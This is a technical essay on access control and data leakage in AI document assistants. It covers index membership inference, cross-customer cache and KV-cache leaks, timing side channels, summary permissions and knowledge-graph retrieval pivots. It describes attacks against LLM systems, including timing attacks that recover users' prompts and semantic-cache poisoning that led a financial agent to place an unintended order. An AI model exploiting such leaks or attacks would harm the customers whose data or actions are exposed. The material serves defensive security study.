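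The attacker needs an ordinary account that can create files and run searches. If the search engine displays scores, she can calculate exactly how many files contain a given word. If it shows only the order of results, she can still estimate the number closely. Büttcher and Clarke calculated that, for a word in 11,000 files, an attacker who can create 2,000 files could place the number between 10,990 and 11,111. They describe an industrial spy who watches the counts for certain chemicals to learn which ones a company is using in a new process. If the search engine also ranks exact phrases, an attacker could eventually use the same leak to recover the text of a whole file, word by word.

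Their solution applies the permissions before ranking, so the formula counts only files the user may search. On a collection of 528,155 documents, for a user allowed to search everything, this made searches 54% slower when the index came from disk and 74% slower when it was already in memory. For users with access to few files, it was faster than filtering afterwards because the engine had fewer files to score. Büttcher's thesis, *Multi-User File System Search* (Buettcher, 2007), builds the permission check into query processing in this way and guarantees that the results are consistent with the file permissions.

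Similarity search over embeddings does not have this flaw. A chunk's score depends only on its own vector and the question's, so adding a hidden document does not change it. But many assistants combine similarity search with keyword search. If the keyword search counts words across the whole index and filters later, the 2005 leak remains. It is harder to exploit through a chat window, since Dana sees a written answer and perhaps a few cited sources instead of a scored list.

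Hidden chunks can affect similarity search in another way, because a filtered search of a shared graph index still passes through forbidden vectors. Han and colleagues' tests showed that such a search misses more of the right results when people ask about data they cannot read. A forbidden document can therefore change which permitted documents Dana gets. Büttcher and Clarke's calculations do not apply to graph indexes, so they don't show how much she could infer from such changes. Response times may also reveal information about hidden documents, most clearly when customers share a cache.

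### Defending an index that everyone shares

Where there are no individual permissions to check, the defender has a harder problem. Naseh and colleagues explain it in terms of the test's scores. To hide which documents are present, the system must either answer questions about them badly, which defeats its purpose, or answer equally well about documents it lacks, in which case it hardly needs the index. (A permission filter escapes the dilemma because it gives good answers to permitted readers and treats everyone else as if the document were absent.)

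The easiest defence is to instruct the model not to reveal what is in the index. Anderson and colleagues told their models to refuse questions about what was in the retrieved material. On the medical data, detection fell from 95% to 9% with Meta's Llama 3, but only from 100% to 67% with Google's Flan-UL2. Flan-UL2's false positive rate fell from 61% to 2% because the instruction stopped it from answering yes indiscriminately. This made its remaining yes answers far more informative to an attacker. A yes answer had multiplied the odds that a document was in the index by 1.6 (100 ÷ 61) before the defence, and it multiplied them by more than 30 (67 ÷ 2) afterwards.

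Another option is to have a language model reword each question before the search. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that their attack escapes three defences, but in their results rewording cut its AUC to between 0.51 and 0.61. An instruction to summarise retrieved text instead of repeating it had a similar effect. These defences work against tests that depend on exact wording, but Guan and colleagues' exam depends on facts, and its accuracy only fell from 99.0% to 98.8% when the system reworded both the questions and the answers.

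Detectors try to recognise the attacker's questions. Guan and colleagues tested their exam questions against three commercial or open-source filters for malicious input, which let through at least 99.7% of them. Mirabel, a detector designed for membership inference, flags a question that is unusually similar to one particular document in the index. Nguyen and colleagues report that it caught more of their attack questions than a general language model, which caught about 6%, but that it also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. They have an interest in showing that defences against their attack fail, but the false alarms are easy to explain, because an employee's precise question ought to be unusually similar to the one document that answers it.

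Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits mathematically how much any single document can affect the answers. Let D and D′ be two indexes that are identical except that one of them lacks one document, and let M be the system that produces an answer, with some randomness. The system is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

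and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. With ε = 0 the two indexes are indistinguishable, which is the strict requirement. A larger ε allows some difference. The definition also limits every membership test, whatever signal it uses, because its true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate.

Each question uses up some of this protection. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 30 answers with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 3. Since e³ is about 20, an attacker who asks 30 questions could detect at most about 20% of the documents in the index at a 1% false positive rate, the same as in the hypothetical test above. After five questions, the limit would be about 1.6%.

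Differential privacy lowers the quality of answers, because systems achieve it by adding enough randomness to the output to hide the effect of any one document. The loss is tolerable if fifty documents support the same answer, but it makes the system close to useless for somebody who wants the notice period in one contract, because that answer has to depend on that contract alone.

Nguyen and colleagues added noise of this type to their RAG system and still measured an AUC of about 0.90 with one of their models. Under ε-differential privacy, no test can have an AUC above e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), so an AUC of 0.90 requires an ε of at least 2.2 over the five questions. The noise they tried therefore gave a loose guarantee at best, and the result does not show that a strict guarantee would fail. A company that wanted a strict guarantee would have to limit how many questions each person may ask or add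 more noise as questions accumulate.

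## Leaks between customers through shared stores and caches

Companies that rent a document assistant usually share its machines, and often its database, with the vendor's other customers. Tenant isolation means that no customer can obtain another's data through the service. The strict version applies the noninterference test to whole companies, so nothing one law firm stores or asks may change what a rival firm sees, including how quickly the rival gets its answers.

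Vendors usually keep customers apart in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | What separates the customers | How it can fail | What one mistake exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Each customer has its own database, ideally with its own password | The application connects to the wrong database | Everything that one other customer has stored |
| Namespaces in one store | Each request names a section of the store, and the search stays inside it | The application takes the name from the user's request instead of her sign-in, so she can name somebody else's section | Any customer whose section name she can supply |
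| A tenant field in every query | Every record carries a customer number, and each query filters on it | A developer leaves the filter out of one query | Everything that query can reach, for all customers |

Separate databases are the safest option and the most expensive, because a vendor with 2,000 small customers has to run and update 2,000 of them. A shared database with a tenant field costs less, but one forgotten filter exposes every customer's documents. Some preview versions of Azure AI Search failed similarly, returning every document to an application without a user token. Even when every filter works, a shared keyword index can leak information through its word counts, which Büttcher and Clarke studied.

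The two leaks that operators have explained best started in software and memory that every customer's requests pass through, not in any of these three places.

### Leaks that operators have confirmed

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history. The same error may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

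OpenAI's servers kept user information in a fast store called Redis and reached it through a pool of reusable connections managed by an open-source library. Each connection had one queue for requests and one for replies. If the server requested Ana's data but cancelled the request before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. When the library reused that connection for Ben, the server read Ana's reply first and gave it to him. Usually the reply was of the wrong type and Ben got an error, but sometimes the type matched and he saw Ana's data. The fault became noticeable when a change to OpenAI's own server at 1 a.m. on March 20 caused a jump in cancelled requests.

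The server had requested the right record, so neither a namespace nor a tenant field would have helped. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who requested it, which works whatever went wrong earlier. OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached a stranger, so the 1.2% is the share of subscribers at risk.

The second case involves Asana, a project-management software company. On May 1, 2025, it released a server that let language models read customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside data. On June 4, it found that the server could show one organisation's data to users in another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists tasks, comments, team information and uploaded files among the data at risk, and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected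 customers. Asana took the server down, corrected the code and, according to UpGuard (2025), asked customers to delete any data they had received from other organisations.

The Asana exposure is confirmed, but UpGuard found no indication that anybody had viewed another customer's data. Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the connector, so the figure of 1,000 probably counts customers that used it, not customers that lost data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* notes that the exposure was limited to each user's access scope. Asana told customers only that a bug in its code was the cause and promised a fuller report on request, so it is unclear which boundary failed.

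The clearest case from 2026 occurred at Cloudflare, which sells access to open language models through Workers AI. From August 27 to September 9, 155 answers from the model GLM-5.3 contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model.

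When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and uses them each time it generates a new token. The software stores these numbers in GPU memory, in the KV cache, so that the model does not have to recompute them. The KV cache holds the content of the prompt in another form.

Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory for the first stage of processing had room for only 681,280. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and assumed that SGLang would return an error for prompts that did not fit. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) reports that SGLang marked the request as rejected, but a later step checked only whether the request had finished, so processing continued. The model then read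 memory that still held other customers' data. Cornelißen explains that such software commonly overwrites this memory without clearing it first, because clearing takes time. The customer received an ordinary reply with a success code. Cloudflare's tests had checked those codes and whether the output streamed properly, but not whether the answers were correct.

The security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak on September 8, and Cloudflare withdrew the model the next day and restored it within six hours. Cloudflare enlarged the memory to about 2.04 million tokens and patched SGLang to reject overlong prompts before any data moves between machines. It now compares the two sizes before launching a model. It found no evidence of deliberate exploitation.

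Only prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, roughly half a million English words, triggered the fault, which probably explains why two weeks of use produced so few bad answers. However, 155 is the number of answers, not the number of customers whose text appeared in them. Digital Matters points out that Cloudflare's account doesn't mention contacting those customers. Cloudflare had been thinking about this kind of risk. Its *Smaller, faster, safer* discusses how to protect the cache that requests share when more of them run on the same hardware.

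Leaks of this kind are easy to miss from outside, so counts based on status pages will be too low. While the model was offline, Cloudflare's public status page reported "increased errors", and the full account came 47 days later. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves Asana's first status notice, which described the connector as "undergoing maintenance". Asana's customers learned the reason on June 16, twelve days after the discovery.

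In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' programs, that could have exposed data left on a disk by earlier customers. Outside researchers reported the flaw before anyone was known to have been harmed. Containers is not a language model service, but the underlying mistake was the same as with GLM-5.3, in that one customer could read storage that still held another's data.

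### Answers stored for similar questions

A cache can also pass content to the wrong person when every part of it works as designed. A semantic cache is one that reuses a stored answer for a similar question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, define a match between two questions p₁ and p₂ as

sim(f(p₁), f(p₂)) ≥ τ

where f is an embedding model, sim a measure of similarity such as the cosine, and τ a threshold that the operator chooses.

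Suppose Dana's company sets τ at 0.9. On Monday the head of human resources asks about Leeds, and the model answers that the company proposes to close the office in March. The cache stores this answer with the embedding of her question. If the embedding of Dana's question on Tuesday has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the stored embedding, the software returns Monday's answer without running the retrieval filter.

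The filter worked correctly for the person who asked on Monday. But the cache entry consists of a question's embedding and an answer, with no link to the memo. If an administrator later removes the finance director from the memo's access list or deletes the memo, the entry stays until it expires or somebody clears the cache. Giving each customer its own cache would stop one law firm from getting another's answer, but Dana could still get the head of human resources' answer because they work for the same customer.

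A stricter threshold doesn't solve this either. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on wrong answers. If the stored answer is acceptable for a share q of all questions, and the cache returns it for a share h, then

share of returned answers that are wrong ≥ 1 − q ÷ h

The proof doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong, so an answer can also count as wrong when the asker isn't allowed to read it. If 5% of the people who ask about Leeds are allowed to read the memo, and the cache gives the stored answer to 60% of everyone who asks, then at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or about 92%, of those answers go to people who aren't allowed to read them. Raising the threshold lowers the 60%, but it doesn't separate the people who are allowed from those who aren't. Even at a threshold of 1, Dana would get the answer if she typed the same question.

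*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that an earlier attack, InputSnatch, extracted 43% to 100% of the targeted content from semantic caches, depending on which of thirteen areas of law the questions came from. The attacker needed an ordinary account and the response times of her own requests.

A shared cache can also let one customer change the answers another receives. Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary user, with no access to the cache or to the embedding model's internals, could make other people's questions match answers she had chosen. This worked in 86% of attempts to replace a model's answers, and in 90.6% when the cache stored an AI agent's actions. In one case study, a financial agent placed an order that its user had not intended. The defences the researchers examined made the cache less efficient. The attack delivers false answers rather than exposing data,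 but it still violates the strict form of isolation, because one customer's activity affects what another receives.

Addagada's remedy for both problems is to split the cache's index so that a lookup finds only entries from the same user or customer. Addagada did not measure the drawbacks of the split, but a separate cache for each employee would answer only questions that the same person had asked before.

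### Prompts that begin alike

A prefix cache reuses the KV cache from an earlier prompt when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. It doesn't store answers. For example, if every prompt in a document assistant opens with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the model can process them once and reuse the results for everyone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CACHEPRUNE* that the reused numbers are identical to those the model would have computed afresh, so the answer stays the same.

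Dana therefore can't read anybody's text this way, but she might notice that the first word arrives quickly, which reveals that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Addagada found that a small model given a prompt with 2,119 shared tokens took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first word when the server had to process everything, and 32.8 when the shared part was in the cache. On a laptop-class chip with different software and a shorter prompt, the times were 1,861 and 173 milliseconds.

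The server looks up stored work by a key. It cuts the prompt into blocks of B tokens, 16 by default in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and gives each block a key:

h₀ = H(first B tokens)
hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, the next B tokens)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that practically no other input shares. Each block's key depends on the key before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches. Two prompts that differ at the fifth token share no blocks, while two that first differ at token 1,990 share the first 124 blocks.

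The formula includes nothing that identifies the sender, and neither does the similarity score in document search. In both cases, the engineers wanted the key to depend only on content, so that anyone's earlier work could save time for anyone else.

How much an attacker can recover depends on what she already knows about the text. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collect the published results in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. PromptPeek recovered 99% of users' inputs using 148 to 306 requests per token, and EarlyBird recovered 89% using about 113. (Addagada gives 100% for EarlyBird.) Addagada warns against comparing such rates, because the attacks had different goals and assumed different prior knowledge. EarlyBird also depended on single-token blocks, a setting vLLM has since removed. With 16-token blocks and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens,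 an attacker who knows nothing about the text would face about 10⁸³ (152,000¹⁶) possibilities for each block.

That protects free text but not text the attacker already has. Someone who holds a complete document needs only one request to test whether it is in the cache. Prompts that software fills in from a template are nearly as exposed, because only one field, such as an account number, differs between users. Addagada considers these template prompts the dangerous case and ordinary chat comparatively safe.

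Dana would find the test hard to run on the restructuring memo, even with a printed copy. Her text would have to appear exactly where the assistant places retrieved chunks, after identical instructions, and she has little control over that in a chat window. A customer who sends prompts directly to a shared model server has that control because they choose every token in the prompt.

### Adding the customer to the key

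The standard remedy is a salt, an extra value that goes into the first key. In Addagada's version the salt for customer p is

σₚ = HMAC(secret, identity of p)

and the first key becomes

h₀ = H(σₚ followed by the first B tokens)

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret. Every later key depends on h₀, so changing h₀ for each customer makes the whole chain specific to that customer. Two firms that send identical prompts get different keys and never match each other's blocks. Computing the salt takes about 1.3 microseconds per request, and vLLM already accepts a salt as an option.

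Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, where it reduced the success rate of the three published attacks from 100% to zero. Addagada concedes that both figures follow from how the simulation was built. The security argument rests on the hash function, which is a better basis than the simulation. The simulation is more informative about weaker measures, such as clearing the cache at the end of each session, which still left one attack with a success rate of 19.5% and another with 9.8%.

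A salt protects only lookups by exact key. It would not fix a semantic cache, because different salts do not make two embeddings less similar. It would not have prevented the GLM-5.3 leak either, because the model read leftover memory without a lookup.

### What isolation costs

Salting a cache prevents all reuse between customers. Chu and colleagues found that giving every user a separate cache increased the time to the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with the 70-billion-weight version. The slowdown depends on how much of each prompt repeats something from another user, which varied widely across the three collections of prompts they studied.

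| Collection | Reuse of the same user's earlier prompts | Reuse of other users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Conversations with many turns | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Sets of tasks built from prompt templates | 0% | 63.1% |

Separate caches keep the reuse in the middle column but lose the reuse in the last. Wu and colleagues report a far larger slowdown, with the first word taking up to 14 times as long to arrive for a 10,000-token prompt. That figure seems to describe one long request that finds nothing in the cache, whereas Chu and colleagues' figures cover whole workloads, in which many requests would have found little to reuse anyway.

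For a document assistant, a salt for each company should add much less computation than a salt for each user. Prompts from different companies mostly have only the vendor's instructions in common. For a busy company, the server would process those instructions once under that company's salt and then reuse the result. The server also needs more memory, because it has to hold a copy for every active company.

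SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, tries to recover some of the performance lost to full isolation by sharing only harmless text. It treats every new block as private until background checks clear the text. These checks use fixed patterns for things like email addresses, then a small language model, and finally a larger one for doubtful cases. Blocks that pass become available to everyone, but SafeKV makes a block private again if the pattern of requests for it looks like probing. This removed up to 40.58% of the delay added by full isolation and raised the number of requests served by up to 2.66 times.

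CachePrune, from Wu and colleagues, marks individual sensitive tokens and shares the rest of the text. The first word arrived up to 4.5 times faster than with no sharing. An attack that tried to guess the hidden tokens from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% of them exactly.

Both systems depend on correctly judging what is sensitive, and they look unreliable at this for company documents. Wu and colleagues justify sharing by observing that users' own words make up 8.8% of the prompts in a public collection of search questions, and that only 0.2% of all tokens are sensitive. They count retrieved passages as harmless, but in Dana's company those passages are the confidential part. A detector that looks for names and account numbers could treat "The Leeds office will close in March" as harmless because it names no person. The access list already records that the sentence is restricted, but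 neither system, as described, checks it.

Addagada proposes putting the salt where private content begins instead of at the start of the prompt. Extrapolating from the timing measurements, Addagada estimates that this would keep about 93% of the caching benefit when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are shared, and about 63% when 1,500 are. Current servers don't offer this option. In a document assistant, the boundary is easy to place because it falls between the instructions and the first chunk. Customers of other applications on the same server could still test guesses about the instructions, which Addagada notes often contain proprietary policy.

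### Hiding the speed-up

Some researchers would rather keep one cache for everyone and hide the time it saves, most simply by adding random delays. In Addagada's simulation, noise of around 20 milliseconds reduced PromptPeek's success rate to below 1% but did nothing against InputSnatch.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows why disguising the response fails. A model server queues requests and starts the next piece of work as soon as the last one ends, so when it skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes earlier. In the paper's test, reusing cached work for 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore detect the reuse from when her other requests finish, even if the response itself is disguised.

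Sun and Xiao measure the attacker's success by her advantage, which is the chance that she answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance that she answers "cached" when it isn't. They replayed a public record of real traffic on one server running at up to half its capacity. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test had an advantage of at least 0.98. The test therefore detected at least 98% of the cached texts and wrongly reported at most 2% of the others as cached, so a "cached" answer multiplies the odds that a text is in the cache by at least 50.

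The advantage stayed above 0.98 with the 20-millisecond noise from Addagada's paper. Sun and Xiao had to add average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response to bring it down to 0.1 on an idle server. For comparison, the cache saved about 0.12 seconds in Addagada's main measurement.

The attack works only if the attacker already has the text and tests for it while the server still holds it. Providers say this period is between five minutes and 24 hours. No other request can arrive during a short window around the test. On the graphics processor Sun and Xiao used, the window stays clear four times in five only if other customers send fewer than about ten requests a second. Servers that process more tokens at a time also hide shorter texts. But an attacker can wait for a quiet hour, and texts of 4,096 tokens or more stayed detectable when the provider spread requests over two or four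 servers, as long as similar prompts went to the same server.

Sun and Xiao also prove that no method of disguising cache hits can speed up customers' requests using one another's text without letting someone with ordinary rate limits detect that the text is cached, because the speed-up itself reveals it. If the provider allows an advantage of ε in detecting cached text, a customer's gain from text written by k other accounts is at most of the order of k × ε. With no leakage at all, only the provider can keep the savings, by skipping the work but releasing each answer when it would have been ready without the cache. This is hard to do exactly because the provider can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken and must add extra delay to cover the uncertainty.

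They conclude that providers who need isolation should use salts. Commercial model providers already limit cache sharing to one organisation, workspace or account, so companies with separate accounts don't share a cache. But the vendor of a document assistant may serve all its customers through a single account with a model provider, in which case their prompts share one cache. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have observed intermediaries that merge their clients in this way.

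To separate companies, the vendor therefore has to send a different salt for each one. If it also wants to separate Dana from the head of human resources, it needs a salt for each group of people who may see the same material, and each added group further reduces cache reuse.

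## Who may read a summary

A chunk can take its access list from the file that contains it, but a summary of ten files has ten source lists, which may differ. The software could give the summary the permissions of the folder where it is saved, but these may be unrelated to the permissions on the documents the model read.

### The intersection rule

Computer security has had an answer since the 1970s. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace it to models by Bell and La Padula and by Denning. Bell and La Padula's model keeps sensitive data from anyone not authorized to receive it. Denning's lattice model gives every value a security class and lets information move only where the ordering of the classes permits. When a program combines two values, the result gets a class at least as restrictive as both.

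If the classes are levels, a summary of an internal report and a confidential one is confidential. If they are access lists, only people who may read every source may read the summary:

R(summary) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

where R(s) is the set of people who may read source s.

At Dana's company, the chief executive, the finance director and the head of human resources can read the restructuring memo. The finance director, the head of human resources and Dana can read the Leeds sales plan. Only the finance director and the head of human resources can read both documents, so only they can read a summary of the two. Dana can't read it because it may repeat the memo, and the chief executive can't because it may repeat the sales plan. The software has only the access lists to go by, so it refuses the chief executive even though this seems unnecessary. The chief executive can ask for access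 to the plan.

The rule follows from the strict requirement that a person should learn nothing that depends on a document she may not read. Without the memo in its prompt, the model might have written a different summary, so the summary depends on the memo even if it never mentions it. Everything in the prompt therefore counts as a source, including passages that seem to have had no effect. An earlier summary in the prompt is also a source, and its list of permitted readers has already been narrowed.

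### When nobody is left

Suppose each document is open to a random 80% of a company's 5,000 employees, and a summary is open only to people who may read all of its sources. On average, 5,000 × 0.8ⁿ people may read a summary of n documents, which is 58 people for 20 documents and fewer than one for 50. Researchers call this growing restriction label creep. The example exaggerates the effect, because documents from one project usually have much the same readers, but a single personnel file among the sources can still restrict the summary to human resources.

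Much of the problem goes away if the software doesn't mix the documents when it writes summaries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) uses the intersection only for text that cannot be split, and otherwise writes one item for each audience. Dana's company could store one summary of the executive papers and another of the sales documents. When the finance director asks about Leeds, the assistant can put both into her prompt. The assistant then combines them for a known reader, and nobody else needs permission to see the result unless she saves or sends it.

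The price is more summaries, up to one for each distinct access list, and no ready-made overview of the whole collection.

A finer method would label each sentence. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a summary can hide which source supports which statement, and suggests linking each claim to its evidence. The assistant could then show Dana only the sentences that rest on the sales plan. But a link records only what supports a sentence, and other documents may also have shaped it. Suppose the sales plan calls next year's Leeds targets provisional. A model that has also read the memo about the closure might include that detail and cite the sales plan, even though it would have left the detail out without the memo. Summarizing the sales plan in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the memo avoids this.

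### Loosening the rule on purpose

Some summaries are harmless even though their sources are secret. A model might work out from confidential personnel files that the company employs 5,000 people, and the intersection rule would show that number only to people who may read all of those files. The remedy is declassification, a deliberate and recorded decision to let more people read a particular text than the rule allows. For example, the chief executive declassifies part of the memo when she announces the closure to all staff.

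In Liu's design, a stored item is declassified by a grant, which names that item and an exact set of people. Only an authenticated person can issue a grant, so instructions planted in a document can't make the model widen the document's audience. A grant also doesn't extend to text later derived from the item. If Dana receives a grant for a summary and the model then uses that summary to write a digest, the software bases the digest's readers on the summary's original list, which doesn't include her. Otherwise she might still be able to read the content in the digest after somebody withdrew the grant.

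Permission to read a document does not by itself give someone the authority to share it, so the finance director should not release the summary merely because she is on both access lists. The natural person to approve a new reader is whoever controls the source that reader cannot open. For Dana, that is the chief executive, who is responsible for the memo. For the chief executive, it is whoever controls the sales plan. If the reader lacks access to twenty sources with different owners, a company will probably need one officer with authority over all of them. The approver should see the exact wording, and a rewritten summary should need a new approval.

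Approving texts one at a time is slow, and people who approve hundreds a day stop reading them. A hospital may prefer a standing rule, such as letting all staff see average waiting times even though few may open patient records. But staff can combine summaries released under such a rule to learn something that no single summary reveals. If the average wait for 50 patients is 40 minutes, and the average after one more patient is 41, that patient waited 51 × 41 − 50 × 40 = 91 minutes.

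### What only the combination reveals

The intersection rule can also be too loose. Dana is allowed to read a notice that the Leeds phone contract will end in March, a facilities list that leaves Leeds out of next summer's repairs, and a training calendar with no Leeds sessions after February. Each document reveals little on its own, but a summary of all three makes it fairly obvious that the Leeds office is closing. The rule lets her read the summary because she is on the access list for every source. Database researchers call this the aggregation problem.

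In the rule's defence, Dana could have read the three documents and drawn the conclusion herself. She was allowed to read every document that contributed to the summary, so even the strict requirement is met. But this defence has the same weakness as relying on badly filed documents to stay unnoticed.

A company that objects to this can restrict the combination by giving any summary about an office's future a shorter list of readers than the rule produces. Software can always allow this, because shortening a list never gives a new reader access. It is harder to foresee which combinations matter, and none of the systems below tries to detect them.

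### Memories that keep their audience

AI agents save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. Liu's system, published in September 2026, is meant for a personal agent that talks both with its owner and with other people. It labels each note with everyone who was present at the time. The note may enter a later prompt only if its label includes everyone then present, or if a grant covers all of them.

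Suppose the head of human resources has such an agent, and it saves a note from her meeting with the finance director. The agent may use the note when the two of them meet again, but not when Dana is in the room. If the software can't identify somebody present, it uses only public notes. It doesn't save a note if it can't determine who was present when the information was shared.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 artificial group conversation histories, using two separately built stores, and compared it with simpler methods. In the table, recall is the share of the relevant, permitted notes that appeared among the five retrieved.

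| How the agent chose notes | Prompts containing a forbidden note | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance alone | 82% | 0.674 |
| Only from the same session | 0% | 0.740 |
| Top 20 by relevance, then a permission filter | 0% | 0.972 |
| Liu's two stores, which check permission before ranking | 0% | 0.972 |

As Liu acknowledges, the zeros follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code applies the rule. The recall figures are more informative. Without a permission check, notes about other people displaced relevant ones, so the check improved retrieval as well as protecting the notes. The simple filter did equally well because each question had at most eight of these distractors, too few to fill all 20 candidate places, though forbidden chunks can do so in a large collection.

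The evidence is limited because one program generated all the histories, one model answered the questions, and the search used only keywords. The ranking used word counts from all the notes, so the leak that Büttcher and Clarke found in shared keyword indexes remains possible, and Liu excludes it from the guarantee. The planned test of whether the agent would confuse one person's facts with another's was inconclusive, because the agent did so in only 7 of about 10,000 answers even without a check.

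Liu tested summaries and other derived notes far less. In eight cases, the intersection rule always kept the derived note available, while a rule that discarded all mixed notes kept none. But in this design the agent's owner belongs to every audience, so an intersection always has at least one reader. A company-wide assistant has no such person unless the company accepts an account that can read everything.

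Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also keeps labels on stored results, so when an agent reuses a result in a later request, the original label comes back with it. On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks for AI agents, strict labels cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version in which later requests build on earlier ones. Most of the loss came from labels for trustworthiness, which spread in the same way as secrecy labels. Anything the agent makes from an untrusted web page is untrusted too, and the system won't let the agent base an important action on it. The figures therefore show how much spreading labels can reduce task completion, but they don't measure the effect of the intersection rule.

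### Withdrawing a source

When a company deletes a document or withdraws it from use, the text made from it should be removed too. In Liu's design, every note records its sources, and a note becomes unusable as soon as any of its sources does, including sources it draws on through other notes. Liu describes this design but does not test it.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, October 2026) describes the record-keeping in more detail. Its inheritance rule lets an agent use derived memory only where the agent may use all of the inputs. Each source also has a revocation counter, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the owner revokes or corrects the source. When the agent writes a summary, the software copies the current counters of the summary's direct and indirect sources into its label.

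Suppose a summary draws on the memo and the sales plan, both with counters at 0. The chief executive then withdraws the memo, and its counter goes to 1. The next time the agent retrieves the summary, the software compares the memo's recorded counter, 0, with its current counter, 1, and rejects the summary's label. A summary of the sales plan alone stays valid. The software checks each copy when somebody tries to use it, so it doesn't have to find every copy in caches, search indexes and backups. It keeps the current counters outside the backups, so restoring an old backup doesn't make the summary's old label valid again.

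ClawMMU is an unimplemented design, and Hu and colleagues don't promise that it keeps readable content confidential. They mainly want to stop untrusted text from triggering actions such as payments. A summary that fails the counter check goes through admission again as if it were new content. To protect a secret, the software would have to refuse the summary or have the model write a new one from the remaining sources.

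If the finance director is removed from the memo's access list, the head of human resources may still read the summary, but raising the memo's counter would invalidate it for both of them. It is simpler to store the list of sources with the summary and check the reader against each source's current permissions, because a person is in the intersection exactly when she is on every list. This takes one check per source, so it is easy for ten documents but slow for ten thousand, and the result is only as current as the permission data. None of these methods can withdraw a summary that somebody has already read or pasted into an email.

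### Graphs built from many documents

Some RAG systems build a knowledge graph as well as a vector index. Software picks out the people, places and things (entities) mentioned in the documents and records how they are related. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents. An entity such as "Leeds office" may link to chunks of the sales plan, the memo and a canteen menu. Under the intersection rule, very few people could read a description of that entity written from all three. Thornton (2026) reports in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* that the usual tools for building graphs attach no ownership label to entities.

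When Dana asks about her sales targets, the vector search correctly returns a permitted chunk of the sales plan. That chunk mentions the Leeds office, so the system follows the link to that entity and collects the other chunks linked to it, including those from the memo. Thornton calls this a retrieval pivot. In this type of graph, the forbidden chunk is two steps, or hops, from the permitted one, with the entity in between.

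Thornton measured how often this happened in three collections. In all of them, the vector search had a working permission filter and leaked nothing by itself.

| Collection | Groups that should stay apart | Ordinary questions that brought in forbidden material | Forbidden items per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | Four organisations | 95% | 16.0 of about 110 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | Five departments | 70% | 7.1 of about 45 |
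| 887 sections of annual reports | Four industries | 8.5% | 0.4 of about 39 |

The leaks occurred without anyone planting anything or asking an odd question. The invented documents shared names of staff, suppliers and technical standards, as real ones would. Rebuilding the collection without deliberately shared names barely helped, and 93% of a set of probing questions still caused leaks. The extraction software also treats dates and sums of money as entities, which connect documents that have nothing else in common.

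The rates depend heavily on the collection, and the groups were partly artificial. Thornton assigned the Enron emails to departments and used keywords to judge their sensitivity, while the annual reports were public. The counts also cover only what entered the prompt, but in a further test with three commercial models, some of the forbidden entities appeared in the answers.

The remedy is to check authorization again at each hop instead of only at the start. For a user u and a node v that the search reaches, Thornton's check is

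auth(u, v) = (tenant of v = tenant of u) and (sensitivity of v ≤ clearance of u)

It eliminated the leaks in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. It relies on accurate labels, so the system must assign them itself rather than let uploaders choose them.

The version that Thornton tested lets the search run freely and then removes forbidden nodes from the results. Entities have no tenant, so they all fail the check, and the model loses every entity description, including harmless ones. Thornton concedes that this amounts to turning off travel through entities. But the search apparently still reached permitted chunks through entities, since 50 to 56 items per question survived in the invented collection, against 10 for vector search alone. A version that stopped at the first node to fail the check would lose those chunks too.

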